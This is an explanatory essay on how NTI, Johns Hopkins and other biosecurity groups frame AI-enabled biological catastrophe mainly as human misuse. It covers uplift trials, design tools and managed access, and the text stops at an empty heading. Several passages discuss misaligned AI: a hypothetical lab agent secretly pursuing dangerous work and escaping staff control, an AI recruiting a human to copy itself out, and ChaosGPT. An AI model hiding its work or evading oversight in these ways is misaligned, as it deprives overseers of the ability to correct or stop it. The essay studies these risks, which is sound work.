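# How NTI, Johns Hopkins and other biosecurity experts frame AI-enabled biological catastrophe as human misuse

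## The misuse frame and Sandbrink's split between language models and biological design tools

Biosecurity is the effort to keep people from using living organisms, or the science of living organisms, to cause harm. Since 2023 a growing share of that effort has gone to artificial intelligence, and specialists call the overlap between AI and the life sciences AIxBio. They worry most that AI will help cause a biological catastrophe, a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 or far worse. In most of what they write, people cause the catastrophe. A state, a terrorist group or a lone scientist uses an AI system to make a weapon, or a researcher working with an AI system has an accident. Specialists write much less often about an AI system that sets out to cause a catastrophe without being asked. This pattern fits the way the field sorted dangers before AI arrived.

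### Natural, accidental and deliberate events

Health and security officials classify outbreaks by origin, as natural, accidental or deliberate. Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues (2021), in *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety*, match each origin with its traditional defence: public health measures for natural disease, laboratory biosafety for accidents and negligence, and biosecurity, including disarmament, for deliberate release. The U.S. government's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) uses the same three origins, and the interview study *Four moral models of global health security* (2026) still treats them as the standard policy distinction. Investigators often struggle to establish an outbreak's origin afterwards, as the dispute over COVID-19 shows, but the scheme depends on knowing it because accidents and attacks require different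 remedies.

For a deliberate event, analysts ask who the "threat actor" would be, meaning the party assumed to cause the harm. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), from the Washington security non-profit the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is a standard version of this analysis. It distinguishes states from nonstate actors and considers whether each has both the intention and the capability to cause a catastrophe. Yassif and her co-authors think the best course with terrorist groups is to deny them materials, equipment and expertise, because these groups usually lack money and trained staff and some want mass death for its own sake. Denial hardly works against a state, which has the staff and the money, but other governments can persuade it that a biological weapon is not in its interest through greater transparency, better tracing of outbreaks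 to their source, and penalties.

Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divides the range more finely. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he listed five tiers: novices, highly capable individuals, and three kinds of group, each with more people, money, know-how and ability to evade the police than the last.

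In this kind of analysis, the actor supplies the intent, and AI adds to the actor's skill or substitutes for resources. Accident analysis also starts from people. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that covers the situation as of autumn 2023, Batalis notes that a chatbot might leave safety precautions out of an experimental plan and endanger a well-meaning user. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Britain, adds "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intent is benign or ambiguous. AI may increase the number of these actors.

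### Misuse, and an AI acting on its own initiative

Outside biosecurity, AI safety researchers distinguish cases by which party is the adversary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally having the AI do harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the AI knowingly doing harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's other two categories are mistakes, in which the AI does not know that its output will do harm, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault.

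If a member of a violent sect asks a chatbot for help producing a pathogen and gets it, that is misuse. By contrast, a drug company might put an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using other software or equipment, in charge of a laboratory. If the agent began work on something dangerous that nobody requested and hid it from the staff, it would be pursuing an aim that its developers and users did not give it. If the staff could no longer direct, correct or stop the agent, they would face what safety researchers call loss of control.

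Biosecurity writers use "misuse" more loosely than Shah and colleagues do. Yassif and colleagues write of "accidental or deliberate misuse", which covers any harm in which a person directs or uses the tool. This includes two of the three traditional origins, accidental and deliberate. The case of the drug company's agent fits none of the three well, because the event is an accident from the company's point of view but the agent planned it.

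The two dangers call for different defences. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities by securing the model against theft, vetting users, monitoring requests and training the model to refuse. To address misalignment, they want training that produces a well-behaved system and, in case that fails, controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Some measures, above all monitoring, serve both purposes, but others may reduce one danger while increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause terrible harm.

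Real cases could involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Surveys of the field still tend to classify biological risks as misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control in another chapter, under malfunctions.

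### Sandbrink's two classes of tool

Much of the AIxBio literature adopted the misuse frame in the form that Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, gave it. His paper, which he posted in June 2023 and revised until that December, separates two kinds of AI that people had tended to discuss together. Large language models (LLMs) are general models trained mainly on text, such as those behind chatbots. Biological design tools (BDTs) are models trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological parts. Sandbrink claims that the two change the danger in different ways because they help different people.

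He describes four routes by which LLMs could assist misuse. The simplest is teaching, in which a model explains dual-use science (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) to someone who would otherwise have to find and understand it alone. LLMs could also help turn scattered knowledge into a plan. The third route is laboratory guidance. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down, and an assistant that can look at images and troubleshoot might supply some of it. The last route is autonomous science, in which AI systems carry out research with little human help. Automated science is a broader term for any use of AI and robots to perform one or more steps of research.

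In Sandbrink's account, BDTs matter mainly to people who already have skill. They could raise the ceiling of harm by making possible pandemic pathogens substantially worse than any seen to date. They could also make biological weapons more attractive to states, since a more predictable and better targeted weapon removes one reason for restraint, which Yassif and colleagues describe as the risk that an attack meant to be limited could spread much further than planned. Finally, BDTs could weaken synthesis screening, the checks that DNA providers make on orders and customers, because lists of known hazards are less useful against new designs. Of all the routes in the paper, the appeal to states comes closest to changing an actor's intent, and that actor is a human government.

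The paper summarizes its argument in a two-by-two figure, with LLMs absent or present along one side and BDTs along the other. With neither, few actors can cause grave biological harm, and the severity of that harm is limited. LLMs alone increase the number of capable actors but leave the worst outcome roughly unchanged. BDTs alone make the worst outcome worse, but only a skilled few can cause it. With both, many actors can cause this greater harm. The NTI adapted the figure for a report later in 2023.

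Sandbrink's remedies follow the same division. He asks for independent tests of models before release and careful thought about managed access, which limits a tool to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. He considers universal and improved screening of DNA orders essential.

The passage on autonomous science is about labour, though it could easily be read as a warning about AI with its own agenda. A weapons programme needs trained people, and a small group may be unable to find them, pay them or keep them quiet. Autonomous systems could provide the work and skills that such a programme would otherwise have to recruit. The person in charge would still set the aim, so in terms of the older analysis, the AI supplies nearly all of the capability and none of the intention. Sandbrink does not discuss there what the system might pursue if left to itself, but one consequence of his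 argument points toward that question. Human staff can refuse, resign or go to the police. If AI replaces them, that check depends instead on whatever disposition its developers have managed to train into it.

Sandbrink became more cautious about LLMs while he revised. In the June abstract, he wrote that models such as GPT-4 were already able to provide dual-use information that could have enabled historical weapons efforts to succeed. In the December abstract, he wrote that GPT-4 and its successors "might provide dual-use information and thus remove some barriers" that those efforts met. He concludes that LLMs "may" lower barriers to misuse, but writes that BDTs "will expand the capabilities of sophisticated actors". His claim about BDTs is firmer but harder to test, because nobody can responsibly build a worse pathogen to see whether the tool works.

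### Testing whether LLMs lower barriers

The evidence on LLMs was thin in 2023. Sandbrink cites a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens, but he notes that it had no control group, so nobody could tell how far the students would have got with a search engine. Batalis raised the same doubt that autumn. Neither had a measure of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI than with other resources, such as an internet search.

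Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, added a control group and moved the test from the classroom to the laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received a goal for each task but no protocol. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

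The LLM group could use OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 family, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when the trial was well under way. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so classifiers cannot explain the outcome.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was poorly able to detect a real difference because far fewer people finished than its planners had expected. They had assumed success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

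Weaker evidence suggests that the LLMs helped somewhat. The LLM group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one of those four, a basic task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have slightly reduced the chance of success or well over doubled it. A larger benefit looks unlikely, at least for these novices with these models.

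Records of participants' activity suggest why the models helped so modestly. For one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would have trouble noticing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone's hands conveys a skill that text does not. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check.

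The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The two studies' results are compatible. Of Sandbrink's routes, teaching and planning have the better support. Laboratory guidance seems to help beginners little, and neither study tested autonomous science, since the participants in the Boston laboratory did the work by hand.

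Studies of novices may also miss the people whom AI helps most. Moulange told Wiblin that uplift is greatest for people who have real skill but cannot yet do everything unaided. He pointed to Anthropic's studies of PhD-level biologists, in which the benefit grew from one model generation to the next, and to a written test of virology troubleshooting on which leading models scored about 45% and human experts 22% in their own specialities. A written test doesn't measure hands-on lab skill, which the Boston novices struggled with, but trained biologists need less help with that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the matter as unsettled. If Moulange is right, the "lower barriers" half of Sandbrink's split applies more to graduate students than to amateurs.

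Every model in the trial is now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case or as an estimate of what happens when developers connect LLMs to specialised software and laboratory automation.

### When agents operate the design tools

A practical reason to treat LLMs and BDTs separately in 2023 was that BDTs were hard to use. Users had to choose the right tool, set its parameters, write some code and judge the results, and Batalis thought novices were unlikely to succeed. She added that this would change if chatbots could translate plain-language requests for the tool, which they could only partly do at the time.

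By 2026 they could do much more. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in April, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black start from Sandbrink's division and argue that agents are blurring it. They say LLMs "raise the floor" and biological models "raise the ceiling". An agent that runs a biological model for its user does both, because it lets a less experienced person use the tool and lets an expert try far more designs. They also expect agents to make it easier to modify existing biological models and build new ones. Safeguards that rely on coding being difficult would then soon stop working.

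Righetti and colleagues' analysis also gives a reason to doubt that agents would raise the ceiling, because coding may not be what limits the most dangerous tools. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the public data behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If such data is the main limit, agents could spread existing tools quickly without making the best ones much more powerful. They think data may well be a strong bottleneck, but leave the question open.

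In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, tested how well agents could choose and operate such tools. They asked seven LLMs which tool suits a given function, and many scored at or near 80%. All seven did worse when the question placed the task inside a realistic research scenario. In two case studies of operating a tool, the agents showed some ability, but most could not repeat their successes consistently, and they frequently failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unsupervised. The leading closed models, which cannot be downloaded, often refused or were blocked by filters when a task looked risky. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the results, so even a knowledgeable user may not be able to predict which instructions will work.

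These early stages of the work all take place on a computer. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes giving information from carrying out research. It finds that agents are increasingly good at planning and at running software or robots, but still poor at hands-on laboratory work and at interpreting ambiguous physical results. It therefore expects agents to lower barriers unevenly. Someone with a laboratory and some training gains more from an agent that runs design software than someone with neither does.

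Sandbrink's split therefore works better as a distinction between two effects than between two tools. Enabling more people to cause harm is still different from making the worst case worse, and the two require different evidence. But an LLM agent with access to a BDT can contribute to both, so a policy that assigns one effect to each class of model will not cover the combination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry group's brief, still uses the old division while also describing agents that coordinate several biological tools.

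In these studies, the agents carry out tasks that people give them. Righetti and colleagues write about what agents could let "threat actors" do. Lee and colleagues varied the amount of biological detail in their prompts to imitate people with more or less knowledge, then measured how far the agent got with its assigned task.

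## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2023 report and its later work

NTI's biology team came to AI after several years of work on safeguards for companies that make DNA to order. By 2023 it was setting up an international organisation to support these companies' screening. That work aimed to stop customers who want DNA for a weapon, and the team's long report on AI, published in October 2023, focuses on users with similar intentions. In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) examine what AI can do for people who engineer living systems, what follows for biosecurity, and how to guard against misuse without holding back useful research.

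Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant who had worked at the White House, wrote the report with four co-authors. Nicole Wheeler applies machine learning to pathogen genomes at the University of Birmingham. Jaime Yassif runs NTI's biology programme, and Christopher Isaac is a biochemist on NTI's staff. Sabrina Chwalek was a computer science student who had worked for an AI safety non-profit. They held structured interviews with more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biology and technology governance, then discussed their preliminary findings with interviewees and others at a virtual workshop in August 2023.

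Carter and colleagues did not try to bring these experts to a consensus. Most of the report describes what "many", "some" or "a few" of them believed, without giving numbers, and the recommendations are the authors' alone. The participants included several people who had thought about advanced AI, among them Sandbrink and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What the questions assumed

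The chapter on biosecurity opens with four questions: what the main concerns are, "if any", about applying AI to the life sciences; whether AI will reduce barriers to engineering pathogens, and what obstacles will remain in the next two to five years; which tools carry "the biggest risk of misuse"; and how scientists can use AI to improve biosecurity. The words "if any" leave the first question open to almost any answer. In the second, "barriers" and "obstacles" imply a person who is trying to get past them.

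An expert who feared an AI with its own aims could have said so in answer to the first question, but none of the four questions was about that. The short time horizon may also have discouraged such answers, since many people in 2023 thought an AI that could run a biological project by itself was a long way off.

### Three kinds of AI and the hurdles that remain

Carter and colleagues follow Sandbrink in separating LLMs from BDTs, adapt his figure, and treat automated science as a third category.

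Nearly all the experts thought that a malicious actor could use an LLM to learn how to do harm with a biological agent, but they disagreed about how much that would matter. Some argued that a chatbot adds little to an internet search, and that a beginner would not notice when it made something up. The experts also disagreed about how much tacit knowledge a chatbot can pass on, and how much of it an attacker needs. Later trials of novices addressed several of these doubts. The experts expected LLMs to help a scientist from one field learn a neighbouring one, partly because such a person can better tell good advice from bad. Moulange made a similar argument in 2026, that AI may do more for people with some training.

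The experts disagreed about how quickly biological design tools (BDTs) would advance. Some expected that within five years the tools would be able to design functions unlike anything in nature. Others doubted such fast progress, because biological data are scarce and living systems are hard to measure. Specialists in protein design reported that 20 to 50 percent of designs worked in their most successful tasks, so even a good tool produces many failures that someone has to sort through in a laboratory. Designing a single protein is also far easier than predicting how a whole organism will behave inside a human body, let alone in a population. This is why some experts worried more about modest changes to existing agents than about wholly new ones.

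A malicious actor with a design would still need biological materials, a laboratory and the training to build and test it. Experts on biological weapons added that much of the difficulty is in predicting how a weapon will interact with the world outside the laboratory, which they thought AI was far from being able to analyse. They gave COVID-19 as an example. Scientists had the virus's genome early on but could not predict from it how the pandemic would develop, because its course depended on immunity, public health measures and how people behaved.

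These hurdles all concern a human attacker's resources. They would also hamper an AI with no human partner, perhaps more severely, but Carter and colleagues do not make that comparison.

### ChaosGPT and the risks of automated science

Carter and colleagues give examples of automated science going back to 2009, when researchers built a robot that worked out the functions of little-known yeast genes and needed people only to refill its supplies and remove its waste. They also describe AutoGPT, a program that chains the outputs of an LLM to pursue a goal. They judged that AI could so far automate only parts of biological research. Laboratory robots worked poorly with unfamiliar equipment and some kinds of cell, and LLMs tended to lose track of long plans.

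The report devotes one paragraph to the risks of automated science. Few experts raised concerns about malicious actors misusing it. Those who did pointed to ChaosGPT, a program that a person had instructed to destroy humanity, and thought someone might one day design a similar program to misuse biology. Such a program could, for example, use BDTs and outsource the laboratory work.

ChaosGPT is the closest the report comes to an AI acting on its own initiative, but it is still a case of misuse, because a person gave it its purpose even though it could choose its own steps. In Sandbrink's account of autonomous science, AI replaces the staff of a weapons programme while a person stays in charge. With a program like ChaosGPT, the person could walk away after the first instruction. Misuse could then lead to loss of control, since the agent might carry on after its maker had second thoughts or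 could no longer stop it, though the malicious intent would still have come from a human.

The paragraph's remark that few experts raised concerns refers to misuse "by malicious actors". That description does not obviously cover misaligned AI, such as an agent that does harm nobody told it to do, so the remark doesn't show how many interviewees worried about that risk.

The other concerns in the paragraph are more conventional. Some experts thought automation could contribute to a larger weapons programme, such as one run by a state. Another concern was that automated public health experiments would produce data on dangerous traits, which developers could use to train more capable BDTs.

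Some experts had a different worry, reported earlier in the chapter on capabilities. They said that most people who use AI tools do not understand how they work and may trust the outputs blindly. Users may also assume that an algorithm handles information as a person would, and so be unprepared when it fails in a way no person would. This danger does not require a malicious person or a hostile AI, and Shah and colleagues would class it as a mistake. Carter and colleagues do not return to it when they assess the biosecurity risks of automated science.

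### The layered defence and the six recommendations

The experts think no single measure would remove the risk, so Carter and colleagues propose a layered defence. They describe each measure as a hurdle that makes a malicious actor less likely to succeed, or makes success less likely to lead to a global catastrophe.

The first layer is guardrails on the AI models. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, have specialists test it for dangerous abilities before release, and monitor its use afterwards. Many experts regarded control of access as fundamental, because developers can no longer enforce a model's built-in safeguards once they release it openly. This is a difficulty for BDTs, which often come from academic groups that regard open sharing as part of good science. The second layer applies when a digital design is turned into physical material, mainly through synthesis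 screening and checks on the customers of contract laboratories. The third layer, pandemic preparedness, limits the damage if the others fail. It depends least on assumptions about who attacks, because a vaccine works the same way whoever or whatever started the outbreak.

The six recommendations put these layers into practice:

1. Set up an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers and biosecurity experts can work out guardrails and share good practice.
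2. Make national governance much faster and more adaptable, and expect some experiments in it to fail.
3. Put the most promising existing guardrails to use on a large scale.
4. Research the guardrails that still raise open questions, such as controls on BDTs, computing power and training data.
5. Strengthen controls where designs become physical, including legal requirements for DNA screening.
6. Use AI to build better systems for detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments.

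The fourth recommendation covers ideas that the experts doubted. Many were pessimistic about restricting computing power, because people can train BDTs and adapt large models on modest equipment. The objections to restricting data were that public databases already hold much of it and that public health work depends on it.

NTI later set up an international forum, the AIxBio Global Forum. Much of NTI's later work has focused on BDTs, which the 2023 report found most lacking in guardrails.

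### Two meetings in 2025 and a joint statement

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran a tabletop exercise for 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a new virus appears in several cities of a fictional country in July 2026 and spreads around the world. Investigators find signs of genetic engineering. By August 2027, the pandemic has caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

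An extremist group, KILL-9, used BDTs to help engineer the virus and released it on purpose. The group has money, trained microbiologists and virologists, and apocalyptic goals. Its members expect to sit out the pandemic on a self-sufficient rural compound. In the terms of Yassif's earlier analysis for NTI, KILL-9 is a nonstate actor with a terrorist's intent and unusual skill.

Participants found the scenario plausible and compared KILL-9 with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to develop biological weapons, and with al Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan. Such groups failed mainly because they lacked expertise or the authorities caught them in time. Participants thought AI might provide the missing expertise. They disagreed about how much AI would help states. One argued that governments already have the experts they need and so gain less from AI, while others stressed that AI could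 make a state's weapons more effective.

The discussion involved more AI autonomy than the scenario did. Severance and colleagues report that participants imagined a near future in which a person describes a goal to an LLM, which then directs BDTs and robotic laboratories with little human involvement or oversight. Two years earlier, experts had suggested that ChaosGPT might "someday" have a biological counterpart. By early 2025, senior officials and scientists could imagine the necessary equipment existing in the near term, though they still imagined a human user starting the process.

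In the final stage, participants recommended ways to prevent the misuse of BDTs. They favoured managed access and were most sceptical of controls on training data. An exercise built around an attack can test defences against attackers, but it gives participants little reason to think about an event with no attacker. Their judgement that this scenario was realistic does not show how they would have rated a different one.

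In the same month, on 11 February, NTI and RAND held a workshop in Paris for biosecurity experts, AI developers and policymakers, alongside the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) lists the main takeaways. Participants wanted measurable indicators of risk, thresholds that would trigger action before full certainty, and tests of AI tools against "misuse scenarios". Loss of control is not among the takeaways, though somebody may well have raised it, since the list does not record everything said at the workshop.

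NTI's most explicit mention of AI agents creating risks without being asked to came in July 2025, in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, published with the AIxBio Global Forum. The statement describes AI agents that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and are beginning to operate laboratory equipment. According to the statement, without careful oversight these agents "may pursue scientific advances in unexpected ways" that could unintentionally increase biological risks. The same sentence adds the more familiar concern that malicious actors could use AI agents to help develop harmful biological agents.

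The first half of that sentence describes a danger that the ChaosGPT passage left out. Nobody intends harm, but someone asks an agent for a scientific result and the agent takes a dangerous route to it. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on whether the agent recognises the danger. But when the statement describes an especially damaging scenario, the cause is "a sophisticated malicious actor" who uses AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature, then produces and releases it.

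More than 40 people have signed the joint statement. They include Carter, Wheeler, Yassif and Sandbrink, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also signed, and both have warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. Their signatures suggest that biologists aren't the only ones who accept the misuse frame. The signatories may still rank the dangers differently, because people can sign a joint statement that leaves out what worries them most.

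### Managed access and the user behind the tool

In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), NTI called for a written framework for managed access. Carter and Butchello provided one in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), drawing on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop in September 2025.

Carter and Butchello define the risk of misuse by the tool's "misuse-relevant capabilities" and the likelihood that an actor would succeed in using it to cause harm. A full assessment should therefore consider what kinds of adversary exist, what they can do and what might motivate them. Few developers can carry one out, so Carter and Butchello offer them a simpler procedure. They start with what the tool could do if misused, then raise the risk level if, for instance, it was trained on new experimental data or can produce designs unlike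 those in nature.

The level then determines who may use the tool. Requirements are stricter for people who want the whole model than for those who use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests while the model stays on the host's computers.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
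| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

At the lowest level, an institutional email address may be enough to pass the checks. At higher levels the provider looks at identity documents and publications, and for the most dangerous tools it also looks at project plans and funding. Interviewees worried that such checks favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge whether an applicant was legitimate.

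All this evidence concerns a human being and an employer. AI appears as a possible user only in a brief remark by a few interviewees, who noted that an API combined with basic checks can make it less likely that LLMs or other "bots" will get access to a tool. Carter and Butchello do not say whether the interviewees meant bots that people send or agents that seek out tools on their own.

The framework treats autonomy mainly as a property that makes a tool more dangerous. In one misuse scenario for automated laboratories, a system checks the results of production, so a malicious actor would not need the expertise to check them. The verification rules cover only access to software, and Carter and Butchello say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need further oversight to prevent accidental or deliberate misuse.

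### Agents in the 2026 horizon scans

The AIxBio Global Forum also sponsors regular surveys of where the technology is heading. The first, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which NTI published in March 2026, draws on published work and on conversations with 21 experts in late 2025. It gives agents far more space than the 2023 report did. Teran describes systems that correct their own work, revise experimental designs and "independently decide and execute the next step".

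She expects better automated laboratories within 6 to 18 months, along with progress towards laboratories that need no people. Biology research with no human in the loop may arrive within a decade. This concerns her because safety now depends partly on trained scientists noticing when work looks dangerous and saying so. A fully automated laboratory would have nobody to do this, so designers would have to build the checks into the system.

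Teran also foresees "closed-loop" systems, which design something, test it, learn from the result and start again. They could run hundreds or thousands of experiments in the time a human team takes to run a handful. She warns that dangerous capabilities could emerge and improve without meaningful human oversight or a chance to intervene.

Teran does not mention a threat actor in that warning. The missing oversight would be a problem whether a terrorist or a drug company with harmless aims had started the loop. The warning also does not depend on the AI having aims of its own, and Teran never suggests that an agent might have them, hide its work or resist correction. She writes about the absence of people who could catch a problem, which matters for misuse, accidents and misalignment.

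NTI's second *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the spring edition, came out in May. It reports "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools and finds that coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology. It gives more weight to changes in policy, above all a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress that would make synthesis screening compulsory. In a post about the scan, Teran expects closed-loop systems to bring compounding gains in capability that are "difficult to anticipate and hard to reverse". Teran is referring to the spread and growth of a capability, whoever ends up using it, whereas safety researchers use similar language about losing control of AI.

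## Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security: defining the danger by what a model can do

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, part of the university's school of public health, has worked on pandemics and biological weapons for more than 25 years. Its director, Tom Inglesby, signed NTI's 2025 statement, and his staff worry about much the same potential misusers as NTI does. But the Center defines the danger by what an AI model could make possible, while NTI's analysts usually start with a user and ask what AI would add to that person's abilities.

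The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page describes two harms that governance should address at a minimum. In the first, an AI model or tool makes it much faster or easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in research laboratories. In the second, it makes it much easier to create new variants of pathogens or entirely new biological constructs. Both harms involve biological agents that could start a pandemic in people, or its equivalent in animals or plants. The page also covers models that could contribute to these harms in this way only when combined with other tools.

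This definition specifies a capability and an outcome, but not who would use the capability. It covers a terrorist who rebuilds an extinct virus, a curious scientist who does the same and, in principle, an AI agent that does it without being asked. But just before the definition, the Center describes the risk as "high-consequence accidents or misuse", which are the accidental and deliberate origins of the traditional scheme. The staff seem to have had people in mind, even though their definition does not require a human actor.

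### From two harms to a set of tests

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain why they would test for harms on this scale before any others. Jassi Pannu, the lead author, is a physician at the Center who used to develop AI diagnostics at Google. The few studies published at the time mostly tested whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. Pannu and colleagues call that question ambiguous, too narrow and hard to apply to anything but LLMs. They would instead ask whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of high-consequence harm to the public, "regardless of human intent".

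They argue for starting with pandemics partly for practical reasons. Nobody could test every model for every accident or crime it might contribute to, and trying would hold back too much science. Pandemics also differ from other harms because there may be little chance to stop one after it begins.

Pannu and colleagues would also test for capabilities rather than for knowledge of listed pathogens or performance in imagined attacks. Lists go out of date as biologists learn to move traits between organisms. To explain why they avoid imagined attacks, they cite a National Academies panel that in 2006 thought it futile to predict how terrorists or malicious states would misuse biology. So they leave the actor out because they cannot tell which people will attack, not because they suspect that the attacker might be an AI. Although the test doesn't specify an actor, they write later in the preprint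 that the underlying motivation is to find out whether AI increases "the number of bad actors" capable of high-consequence misuse.

In May 2025, a journal published a revised version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025). It focuses on models that work with biological data and borrows two categories from the U.S. government's 2024 policy on risky laboratory research. Category 1 covers work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or harder to counter. Category 2 covers similar work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including re-creating them. For each kind of experiment, the paper describes AI capabilities that could lead to the same result, and it recommends testing for Category 2 first. At the time, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the listed capabilities. This version omits the sentence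 about "human intent."

To test for a capability, evaluators first need a task that suits the model, such as answering questions for an LLM or solving a computational problem for a biological model. Before running the test, they should decide which score is unacceptable and how they will respond to it, for example by restricting access. They may have to use a harmless substitute for laboratory checks, because testing a dangerous design could itself cause an accident.

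The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), sent to the US AI Safety Institute that December, proposes that every initial evaluation cover the two harms. The Center recommended a standard suite of tests so that developers, many of them academics, would not each have to invent their own. Some tests already exist in another form. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, used an ordinary performance benchmark to compare two versions of the model, one trained without potentially concerning viral data. That version did worse on viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not suffer unduly.

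The Center's reason for reusing such benchmarks is also the best argument that capability tests don't depend on who or what is using the model. If a model can predict which variants of a pathogen will escape a vaccine, a vaccine developer can use its score to judge how useful it is, and a security official can use the same score to judge how dangerous it is. The score would be the same if an AI agent were running the model. In the comments, though, the harms to be prevented are still a "biology-related accident or deliberately harmful action".

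### Automation in the preprint

Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the 2024 preprint, had also co-written a 2023 *Nature* paper on LLMs that carry out chemical research autonomously. The preprint accordingly pays attention to automation. Pannu and colleagues note that general models can already direct laboratory robots, and that researchers can pay to use automated "cloud laboratories" remotely. They think combining such tools might one day allow "users or AI agents themselves" to design and make biological constructs with far more precision than people can now.

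In that phrase, an AI agent takes the place of the person doing the work. Pannu and colleagues don't say what might lead an agent to make something dangerous. The accident they describe involves an automated system generating large amounts of data from live pathogens. Some of their remedies would still help against an agent with its own plan. They suggest reviewing autonomous experiments before they run and confining them to secure, controlled environments. A reviewer could stop a dangerous experiment without knowing whether a person or the AI had thought of it.

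They also discuss OpenAI's most serious risk threshold at the time, which a model would cross if, for example, someone could connect it to equipment and have it produce a biological threat "without human intervention". Pannu and colleagues treat this as a step towards measuring capabilities "relevant to accidental or deliberate misuse", though a safety researcher might read it as a warning about loss of control. In the 2025 version they add that some tools "aim to eliminate humans-in-the-loop entirely" and cite an article on regulating advanced agents that Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, but they do not pursue the point.

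### Who causes the harm in the Center's policy proposals

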